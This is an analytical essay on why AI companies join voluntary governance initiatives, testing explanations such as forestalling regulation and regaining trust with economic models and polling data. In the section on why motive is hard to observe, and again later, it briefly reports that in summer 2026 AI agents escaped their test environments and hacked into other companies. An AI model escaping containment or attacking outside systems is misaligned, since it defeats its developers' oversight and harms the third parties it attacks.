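# Why AI companies join voluntary governance initiatives: regulatory attention, trust and other motives

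## Voluntary initiatives by AI companies, and how their motives can be tested

A voluntary initiative in AI governance is a commitment, code or body that several companies join although no law requires them to. The largest AI developers have joined many since 2023. They have signed safety pledges at the White House, founded an industry forum, adopted a European code of practice and handed technical standards to a non-profit foundation. Most of these companies compete for the same customers and researchers.

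A company that promises to test a model before release loses time to a rival that skips the testing, and a company that publishes its models' weaknesses gives material to journalists and competitors. A company that stays out can be a free rider, benefiting without contributing if other companies' efforts calm legislators or reassure the public. Competitors may still accept shared obligations because they want to forestall regulation, by making a law less likely or milder, or to shape the law that does come. They may also want to regain trust or to gain on rivals. Or they may fear the technology and want everyone who builds it to take the same precautions.

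### Five kinds of initiative

In a government-brokered pledge, officials convene the companies, agree on a text with them and announce that they have signed. The standard example is the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which lists eight promises that seven companies made in July 2023.

Companies can also form an industry forum without a government official convening it, as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did that same month when they founded the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, lists its aims as advancing safety research, identifying good practice and sharing information about risks. They opened membership only to organisations that show a strong commitment to safety and that develop and deploy "frontier models", meaning models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced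 existing ones.

A code of practice linked to a law is voluntary in a narrower sense. The European Union's AI Act places duties on every provider of general-purpose AI models, whether or not it signs the code, so a signatory chooses only how to prove that it complies. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that adheres to the code can use it to show compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other methods. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

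Companies can also place a technology in a neutral technical foundation, a non-profit that governs the technology or holds its trademarks so that no single company controls it. The Linux Foundation (2025) set up the Agentic AI Foundation to house projects including the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools.

The last kind, the self-regulatory organisation, is an industry-run body that writes rules for its members and may punish breaches. The usual model is FINRA, which writes rules for all registered broker-dealers in the United States, about 3,500 firms, and examines them for compliance. In 2020 it brought over 800 disciplinary actions and levied $57 million in fines. Congress authorises FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it, so "self-regulation" is a slightly misleading name. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly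 plan an AI counterpart without government oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

### Whom an initiative can address

Lawmakers and regulators are the obvious audience for these initiatives. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum listed working with policymakers among its objectives and offered to feed its work into government initiatives such as the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. Confino (2023) covered the founders' announcement in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* and suggested that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby.

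The White House put four of the eight promises of 2023 under the heading of earning the public's trust. Outside developers, who build products on a company's models and interfaces, have a more specific worry: the company may change its terms after they have built on them. Business customers overlap with developers but have other needs too. A bank that puts a model into its own service must satisfy its lawyers and auditors, and it can show them a code that the supplier has signed. Signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 wrote of building "trust with customers and the public" (text reproduced in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

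Public pledges can also serve a purpose with employees and competitors. Researchers who worry about safety can leave for a competitor, and a pledge gives managers an answer to their concerns. The researchers can also cite it later if managers break it. A company that would accept a costly precaution only if its competitors did too can use a joint pledge to tell them so. A joint pledge also shows which companies declined to sign.

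### Attention is not regulation, and trust has several objects

Regulatory attention means the hearings, bills, investigations and lawsuits that target an industry, whether or not they lead to enacted regulation. In July 2023 the Biden administration published the companies' promises in a document that also announced an executive order in preparation and promised to pursue bipartisan legislation. When eight more companies signed in September, the administration called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Biden issued the order, and Trump later overrode it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the commitments outlasted the order.

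Regulatory attention matters to a company mainly through regulatory threat, which is the company's own estimate of the chance that a costly rule will pass. A widely publicized hearing may not change that estimate if executives believe the legislature will do nothing, while a little-noticed committee vote may double it. A count of statutes is therefore a poor measure of pressure. A company that wants to forestall a law has most reason to volunteer while the law is still pending, though once it is in force the company may still hope to influence how officials apply it. The absence of rules can also be an incentive. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* argues that the lag of policy behind technology gives companies economic and political reasons to write their own rules.

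Trust in an AI company is different from trust in its products. Public trust is the general public's belief that AI companies will act responsibly. Developer trust is outside programmers' belief that a company will keep its terms, interfaces and promises stable enough to build on. Both concern the company, whereas output trust is the belief that an AI tool's answers are accurate. A person can have one kind of trust without the other. A programmer might check every line a coding model writes because it makes mistakes, yet readily build on the company's interface because it has been stable for years. Another might admire the model but refuse to build on it, having lost a product when the same company closed an earlier service. A poll in which people doubt chatbots' answers is therefore weak evidence about what they think of the companies. Similarly, a pledge to keep models from helping with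 biological weapons might repair a company's standing, but it won't make the models' answers more accurate.

### Why motive is hard to observe

A scandal raises regulatory attention and lowers trust at the same time. Sanger (2026) recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the closed environments where their developers were testing them and hacked into other companies. The incidents gave legislators a new reason to act and the public a new reason for doubt. Executives would have wanted a pledge that autumn whether they feared a law, feared for their company's reputation, or were simply frightened by the incidents.

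An observation helps distinguish two explanations only to the extent that it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that wants to forestall a law and a company that wants to regain trust would each sign a pledge after a scandal with probability 0.8. The ratio is 1, so an observer learns nothing from the signature about which company this is. Suppose also that the company would drop the pledge once the bill dies with probability 0.6 if it wanted to forestall the law and 0.2 if it wanted to regain trust. The ratio is then 3, so an observer who began at even odds and saw the company drop the pledge should move to three to one, or 75%, in favor of forestalling.

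A company can also have several motives at once. Its lobbyists, sales staff and safety researchers may all favor the same pledge for different reasons, and they don't need to agree on which reason was decisive. The European Commission offers signatories of its code "more legal certainty and trust", which would appeal to several of these groups. One motive can also be a means to another. Legislators answer to voters, so a company that only wants to avoid a law might first try to win back the public, and for a while it would behave exactly like a company that wanted trust for its own sake.

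### Five tests

No single observation solves this problem, but five kinds of evidence come closer than a signature alone. The table shows what each explanation predicts for each kind.

| Test | Forestalling or shaping regulation | Regaining trust | Gaining on rivals | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies say | Lobbyists cite the pledge against a bill, or as a model for one | Executives cite it to customers and the public | Executives praise standards that their own products already meet | Executives admit risks at a cost to their own sales |
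| When they act | While a bill is moving | After a scandal or bad polls, even with no bill in sight | When a rival leads or a technical standard is still open | After alarming test results, even unpublished ones |
| What the design contains | Reports to officials, penalties just heavy enough to satisfy them | Public results, checkers whom outsiders believe | Duties that cost rivals more than the founders | Checks and penalties that bind the founders too |
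| Who joins | Firms that the rule would hit hardest | Firms with a name to repair or nervous customers | Firms that the terms favor | Firms with the most capable models, well known or not |
| What happens when one pressure eases | Effort fades with the threat, though distrust remains | Effort lasts as long as distrust does | Effort follows market position | Effort lasts as long as the danger does |

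Companies' statements about their motives are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to fake. Aram Gavoor, a law professor quoted in City Journal, writes that companies volunteer "in part to stave off federal or state intervention", but he advocates self-regulation and is describing companies from outside. Executives rarely say this. In the announcement of the Frontier Model Forum's launch, the four executives spoke of responsibility, shared expertise and safe practice, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju said that advanced AI "requires oversight and governance". A company with any of the four motives could have published those statements. Lobbying letters, court documents, warnings to investors and statements against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight.

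Timing is a better test of motive because dates are public and hard to fake, though a company may sign long after it decides to join, since negotiations can take months. The same event can also be counted twice. The Frontier Model Forum was announced five days after the White House pledge of July 2023, in a month when AI companies were in the news and under pressure, so treating the two announcements as independent responses would overstate the evidence.

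The main design questions for a voluntary initiative are who checks compliance, who is told the results and what the penalty is for a breach. FINRA's examiners check stockbrokers and report to FINRA and the regulator above it, and a breach can lead to a fine or expulsion from the industry. The Paris text of November 2026, which Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and three other companies signed, specifies much less. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that non-sensitive results of safety evaluations would go into a public directory, but that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions. The directory fits the trust explanation, but the lack of sanctions fits almost any motive, since it would suit both a company that wants an undemanding substitute for a law and one that wants publicity with little commitment.

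Weak terms also leave room for symbolic adoption, in which a company announces a commitment but leaves its practice largely unchanged. Wang and colleagues argue that companies should disclose whether their promises changed what they did. This disclosure would be useful because a pledge to continue existing practice requires very little of a company, and so reveals very little about how strong its motives were.

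Membership helps reveal motives mainly in the less obvious cases, such as small firms that join and large ones that stay out. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories of its code, from Google and OpenAI down to small firms such as Pleias and Open Hippo. xAI is a partial signatory, and Meta is absent. Small firms have little public reputation to repair, so easier proof of compliance is a plausible reason for them to sign. Meta faces the same law as Google and needs public trust at least as much, so neither pressure alone explains its absence, and an explanation would have to consider how the code's particular terms would burden it. Entry rules also make motives harder to infer. The Frontier Model Forum admits only developers of frontier models, which would make sense if the founders thought such models uniquely dangerous, but also if they preferred to write standards without smaller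 competitors.

The best evidence comes when one pressure eases and the other does not, because the explanations then predict different behavior. Something close to this happened in autumn 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the White House chose a light approach while public concern and calls for regulation were still rising. Companies that cared only about federal rules could have relaxed, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six signatories of the White House accord agreed in December to dates for hiring auditors and convening board committees. This is some evidence for trust or shared danger as a motive, but it is weaker than it seems. State legislatures and the European Union still posed a regulatory threat, and companies that had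 just signed an accord with the president had their own reasons not to be seen neglecting it.

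## The case that companies volunteer to forestall or shape regulation

Around 2000, economists worked out the logic of forestalling regulation, mainly to explain why firms cut pollution further than the law required. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares a citizens' campaign for a new law to a company's entry into a market. A campaign takes time and money, so citizens will start one only if they expect to gain more than they spend. An industry can therefore prevent a campaign by making it not worth starting.

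### Why a modest concession can stop a law

The firms move first and choose how far to restrain themselves. Citizens then look at the remaining harm and decide whether to pay to organise. If they organise, both sides lobby and the legislature settles on a rule. The firms' restraint reduces what citizens could gain from a law, but campaigning for that law costs as much as before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 50 to citizens, and that a campaign for it would cost them 15 and have a 40% chance of success. The campaign's expected benefit is 20, so it is worth running. If the industry first volunteers measures worth 13 to citizens, the law would add only 37, and the campaign's expected benefit falls to 14.8, which is less than its cost. The industry has then avoided the law by conceding about a quarter of what the law would have given citizens. Citizens are also better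 off, because they get 13 for certain instead of an expected net gain of 5 from the campaign.

Maxwell and colleagues point out that firms deter a campaign by overinvesting in making their opponents better off, whereas a company trying to keep a competitor out of its market usually tries to make the competitor's prospects worse. How much the firms have to give depends heavily on the cost of campaigning. If a campaign cost 5 instead of 15, citizens would fight for any remaining gain above 12.5, and the industry would have to concede more than 37.5 of the 50. An industry therefore has to offer much more if its opponents already have staff, donors and mailing lists than if they would be starting from nothing.

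Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals across US states. They used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases when membership rose. This supports the model, but the proxy is imprecise. Conservationists can also organise boycotts, sue factories or embarrass managers in the press, so some of these firms may have been protecting their reputations.

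Companies also negotiate with officials directly. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements between regulators and polluters under a background threat of legislation. A company that faces a 40% chance of a law costing it 100 should accept any agreement that costs it less than 40. Officials should accept any agreement that achieves more than they would expect from a 40% chance of the law. The two sides can settle anywhere between those limits, depending on who bargains better. If the chance of a law rises to 80%, the company should be willing to accept an agreement costing up to 80. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, asked whether such agreements are good or bad news for environmental protection. By this arithmetic, an agreement can achieve more than pursuing a law that will probably fail, but less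 than a law that would have passed.

### When joining pays

The same reasoning gives a condition for a single company. Let p be the probability of a costly law without the voluntary programme, and C the cost of that law to the company. Let p′ and C′ be the probability and cost of a law once the programme exists, and let k be what the programme itself costs. A company that cares only about its expected costs should join if

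pC − p′C′ > k.

Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and joining a voluntary programme costs 20. If the programme doesn't change the law's content but cuts the probability that it passes from 0.4 to 0.1, the company's expected cost from the law falls from 40 to 10. Joining saves 30 on average and costs 20, so the company's expected gain is 10.

These are all the company's own estimates. An executive who thought from the start that the law had only a 10% chance of passing would turn the same programme down, since it could save at most 10. Two companies with identical products may make opposite decisions if their lobbyists disagree about how likely the law is to pass.

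Innes and Sam (2008) list several things besides new laws that polluters may hope to avoid by volunteering, including inspections and enforcement by existing authorities, future liability for environmental damage, and boycotts. The same condition applies to these. For example, a company that worries about an investigation under existing consumer law can treat p as the chance that investigators choose it, and ask how much a good record of voluntary conduct would reduce that chance.

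### The free-rider problem

In the example above, a single company's decision lowers the probability of a law from 0.4 to 0.1. In most industries one company can't do that. Suppose five firms would each face a cost of 100 under the law, and each firm that joins lowers p by 0.06. If all five join, p falls to 0.1 and every firm gains 10, as before. But a firm that joins alone saves only 6 and pays 20 for the programme.

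A firm still does better by staying out when the other four have joined. With four members p is 0.16, so the fifth firm has an expected cost of 16 if it stays out. If it joins, its expected cost from the law falls to 10, but it also pays 20 for the programme, for a total of 30. Each firm therefore does better by staying out whatever the others do, so nobody joins, even though all five would prefer that everybody joined.

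A firm with more to lose may volunteer anyway. If the law would cost one company 400, lowering the probability of the law by 0.06 is worth 24 to it, more than the 20 it pays to volunteer. If companies volunteer to forestall regulation, then, the firms a rule would hit hardest should be the first to join.

The problem also changes if legislators respond only to a united industry. Suppose that p stays at 0.4 until the fifth firm joins and then drops to 0.1. Each firm now knows that the programme will fail without it, so joining is worth 30 to any firm that expects the other four to join. But no firm wants to pay for a programme that then collapses. A convener can solve this by collecting the signatures and announcing them together, as the White House did with seven companies in July 2023.

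Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied a related case, in which an industry must reach a joint emissions target or face a tax on emissions. They found that some firms have an incentive to take part even though others can free-ride. If three members out of five were enough to bring p down, for instance, each of the three would be indispensable, and the other two would benefit without taking part. A pledge can therefore be an attempt to forestall regulation even if some large companies refuse to sign it.

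### Weak threats and certain laws

When a law is very unlikely, companies have almost no reason to volunteer in order to forestall it. If the probability of the law, p, is 0.02 and its cost to a company, C, is 100, a programme that removed the threat entirely would save the company only 2 on average. The company might still sign, but only if the pledge cost less than 2, which could be true of a promise to continue its existing practice.

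Governments may nevertheless promote voluntary programmes most eagerly when they cannot pass binding measures. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied government schemes that offer firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these schemes as a cheap way to pre-empt conventional regulation and an improvement on it. Lyon argued that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax infeasible. If he is right, a pledge that officials broker can be a sign that they have given up on a law, and companies may sign it for the publicity.

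Egorov and Harstad (2017) modeled regulation, self-regulation and boycotts together and found that firms restrain themselves to pre-empt public rules when a regulator is active, and to prevent or end a boycott when none is. So if an AI company makes an expensive commitment when no legislature or agency is likely to act, pressure from the public or customers is a better explanation than a desire to forestall regulation.

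At the other extreme, a law is certain and only its content is undecided. p and p′ are then both 1, and the condition becomes C − C′ > k. If a company's own practice persuades legislators to write a law that costs it 70 instead of 100, a programme that costs 20 is worth joining. Companies have a good chance of doing this in a field they understand better than officials do, because officials can more easily copy a testing procedure that several companies already use than invent one. The European code of practice is close to this case, since signing it changes only a company's cost of proving compliance.

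Companies can benefit from volunteering even if it only delays regulation. Egorov and Harstad found that the possibility of self-regulation saves on administrative costs but also leads to delays. If a law would cost a company 100 a year, a programme that costs 20 and postpones the law by a year saves the company 80, even if the law eventually passes in full.

Volunteering could also backfire. A company that announces precautions admits that there is a risk and shows legislators that the precautions are affordable. If p′ ends up higher than p, the company has paid to make the law more likely. The argument therefore depends on the empirical premise that hearing about voluntary action makes people want less regulation.

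### Does volunteering reduce the demand for law?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this premise with experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, helped with the study of activists.

Malhotra (2019) explains the design in a summary for Stanford's business school. The researchers first asked people how strongly they supported various strict rules, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary alternative and asked again. The alternatives varied in depth, meaning how much each company would do. In a deep programme, companies would make their plastic containers with 70% recycled content, and in a shallow one with 30%. The alternatives also varied in breadth, with either all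 companies in the industry taking part or only half.

Modest programmes made all three groups less keen on stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company joined. The researchers also used the answers to simulate political contests over the rules. Without a voluntary programme, the side that favoured regulation won in 68% of cases. A broad and deep programme cut this to 4%, and a broad but shallow one to 16%.

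The shallow programme thus had about four-fifths of the deep one's effect (52 percentage points against 64). If an industry treated the simulated results as probabilities of a law that would cost it 100, the shallow programme would save it 52 on average and the deep one 64, so the deep one would be worth paying for only if it cost less than 12 more. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", and suggests that this makes it more important for third parties to audit companies and publish their findings.

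The result about breadth also matters for the free-rider problem. If people respond mainly to whether the whole industry has joined, p is closer to the threshold in the second version of the five-firm example than to the steady decline in the first. In that case, each holdout does a lot of damage, so companies have a strong reason to press their competitors to sign.

These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism can work, but the effects they measured are probably larger than those in practice. People who read a description of a recycling programme and then answer the same question again may infer that they are expected to change their answer. Outside a survey, campaigners would also be telling people how little the programme requires. Recycled plastic is also familiar, and anyone can understand what 30% means, but few people could say whether a promise to "red-team" a model (attack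 it in search of weaknesses) is deep or shallow. That might make shallow AI pledges more effective, because people can't tell that they are shallow, or less effective, because people aren't reassured by something they don't understand.

The closest study of AI is about a different question, which kinds of regulation people prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers varied these features independently, they could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

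Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, and government to company authority by roughly 3 points. Those in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured government, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. When the proposals concerned AI in the workplace rather than in policing or warfare, respondents across the seven countries had no clear preference between government and companies. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated the proposals one by one.

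Lundgren and Tallberg's findings are consistent with the idea that companies can forestall regulation, since many people seem willing to accept companies' own rules if those rules put safety first. The findings don't show that this happens, because Lundgren and Tallberg didn't test whether telling people about a voluntary programme reduced their demand for a law.

American polls that ask about the choice directly show a much wider gap. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. These results don't necessarily conflict with Lundgren and Tallberg's, because a direct question prompts people to judge the companies, whereas in their survey the choice of authority was one feature among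 three. AIPI also found that support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the poll offered standards as an alternative. As in the packaging experiments, a milder option drew support away from a harsher one. But a standard can be a legal requirement, so the drop doesn't show that a voluntary promise would have had the same effect.

Three years of pledges have not ended public demand for AI regulation. In YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025), conducted two years after the first White House commitments, 50% of American respondents said that AI should be "much more regulated", compared with 35% for tobacco and 31% for oil and gas. This suggests that if companies hoped the pledges would calm the public, they have had little success. It doesn't refute the forestalling model, since demand might have been even higher without the pledges, and many respondents had probably never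 heard of them.

Part of the reason may be that safety pledges draw attention to danger. A pledge to test whether models could help with biological weapons, for example, may make the company look responsible but also make the technology look frightening. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who consider AI a high risk are more likely to want regulation, but that trust in technology firms was not significantly associated with wanting it. An earlier survey analysis, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), found that trust in companies no longer predicted support for stronger regulation once its model accounted for how risky respondents thought AI was. These are correlations, but they imply that a company can't do much to reduce demand for regulation by seeming trustworthy if people remain afraid of the technology.

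Legislators and their staff are a smaller audience than the public and may react differently. They are more likely to know that a pledge exists, and it could be useful to them, regardless of public opinion, if it gives them a reason not to spend months on a difficult bill. Officials in the packaging experiments did respond to modest programmes, so appealing to legislators and their staff is the more promising route for a company that wants to forestall an AI law.

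### Companies that ask for binding rules

The main objection to the forestalling explanation is that some AI companies have asked for regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should regulate advanced AI, as Morning Consult's *Americans Don't Know What to Think of AI Companies* (2023) noted the following week. OpenAI signed the White House commitments two months later. If it did so to prevent a law, it is odd that Altman had recently asked for one.

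However, a company that wants to minimise its expected costs wants a low p′C′, not necessarily a low p. It can therefore prefer one law that is certain to pass over several that might. Suppose that ten US states are each considering an AI law that would cost a company 20, and that each law has an even chance of passing. The company's expected cost is 100. A single national law that cost 60 and overrode all the state laws would reduce that expected cost by 40, even if the national law were certain to pass.

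Federal pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. According to City Journal, Aram Gavoor, the law professor who advocates self-regulation, argues that writing self-regulation into law can support pre-emption where state rules become conflicting or excessive. The magazine describes the result as close to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Companies that take this route would have to contend with public opinion, since pre-emption of state AI laws did worst with voters in AIPI's poll.

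A company may also ask for a law because it hopes to write it. Amba Kak, a former Federal Trade Commission adviser, helps to lead the AI Now Institute, a research group that has campaigned for AI regulation. In the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, she argues that public fear has made it untenable for technology executives to oppose every rule, and that their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". In the institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, her colleague Sarah Myers West says that OpenAI's calls for regulation always contain a qualifier, such as a limit to artificial general intelligence or to models above a certain threshold, which leaves out everything the company already sells. For such a law, C′ is close to zero, at least until the company's products cross the threshold. The company might also favor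 a rule because it would cost its rivals more.

Many Americans share this suspicion. In June 2026 Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Of these, 43% thought the companies had designed the proposals mainly to benefit themselves, 9% mainly to protect the public, and 15% to do both equally, while the remaining third didn't feel able to judge. These results reflect the companies' reputation rather than their motives, but they do mean that asking for regulation is not an especially good way to reassure people.

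The reply to the objection can explain too much. If opposing a law and requesting one both count as forestalling, then nothing a company does could count against the explanation. But under the joining condition, a company that cares only about expected costs would never seek a law for which p′C′ is higher than pC. For example, if the only law in prospect would cost the company 100 and has a 5% chance of passing, its expected cost is 5, so it would not press for a law that is certain to pass and would cost it 60. A company that sincerely did so would need some other motive, such as fear of what its competitors might build.

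It is hard to tell whether a company that asks for regulation means it, because the request carries little risk when nobody expects the legislature to act. If a speech raises the chance of the law that costs 60 by one percentage point, its expected cost is 0.6, and a day of favorable headlines may well be worth more. A company's record on particular bills and elections is better evidence, since lobbying takes money and can change the outcome. Kak says that OpenAI has in the past opposed some policies and candidates that sought to regulate the industry. That fits the forestalling explanation, although a company could sincerely want regulation and still think that a particular bill was a bad one. Forestalling would be much harder to reconcile with a company spending money to pass a bill that covered products it already sold, when no harsher state or federal bill had a serious chance.

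## The case that companies volunteer to regain public trust

A company may also volunteer because it expects its competitors' mistakes to damage its own reputation. After an accident at one firm, outsiders wonder whether the same thing could happen at the others. If they can't tell careful firms from careless ones, they think worse of all of them. King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) called this shared reputation a "reputation commons", because any firm can damage it and every firm then suffers, much as one herder can overgraze a pasture that a whole village uses.

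### How one firm's accident harms the rest

Firms in the same industry tend to make similar products by similar methods, so news about one is also evidence about the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects several measurements of the harm that one firm's problems do to its rivals. One drug company's recall lowered the value of 50 rivals' shares by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

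The largest AI developers also train their models by similar methods, and few outsiders can inspect the results. When agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, news readers had little basis for judging which other developers' agents could do the same. Competitors don't always suffer, though. If people blame the company and not the technology, its customers may move to its rivals.

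Shared reputation gives companies a reason to police each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five firms has a 4% chance a year of causing an accident that costs every firm 100 in lost goodwill. Each firm then expects to lose 20 a year. A precaution that costs 3 a year would halve a firm's own chance of causing an accident. A firm won't adopt it alone because it would save itself only 2, although it would also save each of the other four firms 2. If all five adopt it, each pays 3 and saves 10. The firms should be willing to sign an agreement to take the precaution, provided they can catch anyone who breaks it.

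Barnett and King argue that a major crisis makes the problem worse because people start to treat small incidents as signs of a large danger. A crisis can also make executives notice that they share a problem. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". If he was right about how executives think, companies should volunteer after a frightening accident even when no legislature is considering a bill.

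The public does, however, view some AI companies more favorably than others. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters in early May 2026. They viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by an average of 20 points, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively, by 20 to 42 points. But when asked which of the eight they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or weren't sure, and Google came first with only 10%. Veleonis advises clients on public opinion, so it has an interest in finding a trust problem. Still, the answers suggest that voters have opinions about these brands but don't know which companies are careful.

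### Labels as a way to stand out

A careful company can try to distinguish itself from the others. Some customers, investors and regulators would reward a careful firm if they could identify one. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) describes voluntary environmental programmes as clubs that set a costly standard and let only members use the club's name. One member's use of the name takes nothing from another's, since outsiders can reward several members at once.

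A company could announce the same precautions on its own, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether it takes them, and it can drop them later. Potoski and Prakash argue that a club is more credible because its rules may be harder to change than one company's policy. Their main example is ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that 250,000 facilities had adopted by 2010. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001 members on average polluted less and complied better with government regulations.

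A strict standard makes a club's name more valuable but attracts fewer members. Having more members makes the name better known, but if membership becomes too common, it no longer distinguishes anyone. LEED, a rating scheme for buildings, deals with this by offering four grades, from Certified to Platinum. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash describe the same tension between attracting members and upholding standards in programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency.

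Companies that worry about their competitors' accidents want careless competitors to join the programme, where they can watch them, while companies that want to stand out would rather keep them out. The White House pledge of 2023 grew from seven companies to fifteen in two months, which fits the worry about accidents better. The Frontier Model Forum required its members to show a strong commitment to safety, which looks more like a way to stand out.

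### Why an unchecked label attracts the worst firms

Suppose a careful company has goodwill worth 60 without a label, and a careless one has goodwill worth 20 after some bad press. If outsiders believe in a new label, any member would have goodwill worth 100. Meeting the standard would cost the careful company 30, because it already does most of what the standard requires, and the careless one 120.

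If auditors check every member, the careful company pays 30 to gain 40, so it joins. The careless one would pay 120 to gain 80, so it stays out, and outsiders are right to trust the label.

Without auditors, the careless company can join and ignore the standard, spending only, say, 5 on a press release. It gains 80 in goodwill, twice as much as the careful company, because it started with a worse reputation. When outsiders eventually learn that half the members are careless, they cut the goodwill they give any member to 60. The careful company now gains nothing from the label, so it leaves or stops doing the extra work. The careless company still gains 40 for its 5, so it stays. Economists call this adverse selection.

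Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, disclosure and sanctions as three "swords" that a club can use against members who shirk. The Paris text of November 2026 includes some disclosure but no sanctions. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for an outside auditor, but a committee of each company's own board would evaluate the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Customers can't use those reports to tell careful signatories from careless ones unless the companies publish them.

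A programme meant to regain trust may also need the threat of law to work. Andrew King, who co-wrote the reputation research, writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes use pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. So a company that only wants to regain trust might still benefit from a regulator that could punish its less careful competitors.

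### How trust in AI companies has moved

Most polls about AI ask about the technology, which people can fear without blaming the companies. But in February 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Pew had asked the same question in August 2024.

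Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the latest results of a survey series with Bentley University. Bentley University reports the question as "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" This is a looser measure of trust in AI developers, because "businesses" could include any bank or shop that uses AI. When Gallup (2025) asked 3,007 adults in May 2025, only 3% answered "a lot".

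To measure worry about AI itself, Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the latest survey in the series, covered 3,488 adults in June 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in two successive years whether AI would do more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives.

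| What people answered | Earlier surveys | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to handle AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 59% (August 2024) | 59% (February 2026) |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 21% (2023), 31% (May 2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | 62% (August 2024) | 67% (February 2026) |
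| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 38% (December 2022), 52% (summer 2023), 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |

Trust in companies has stayed low but hasn't collapsed. Pew found little change between two surveys 18 months apart, while Gallup found that trust rose by ten points between 2023 and 2025 and then fell by four. Both could be right, since Pew may have missed a rise and a fall between its surveys. Gallup found a sharper fall among adults under 30, from 30% to 20% in a year.

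Some of this distrust predates today's chatbots. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) noted that Americans' feelings towards technology companies had worsened dramatically since 2015, and that surveys consistently found strong distrust of Facebook. Attitudes to AI also differ between countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people in many of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed became more likely between 2022 and 2025 to say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

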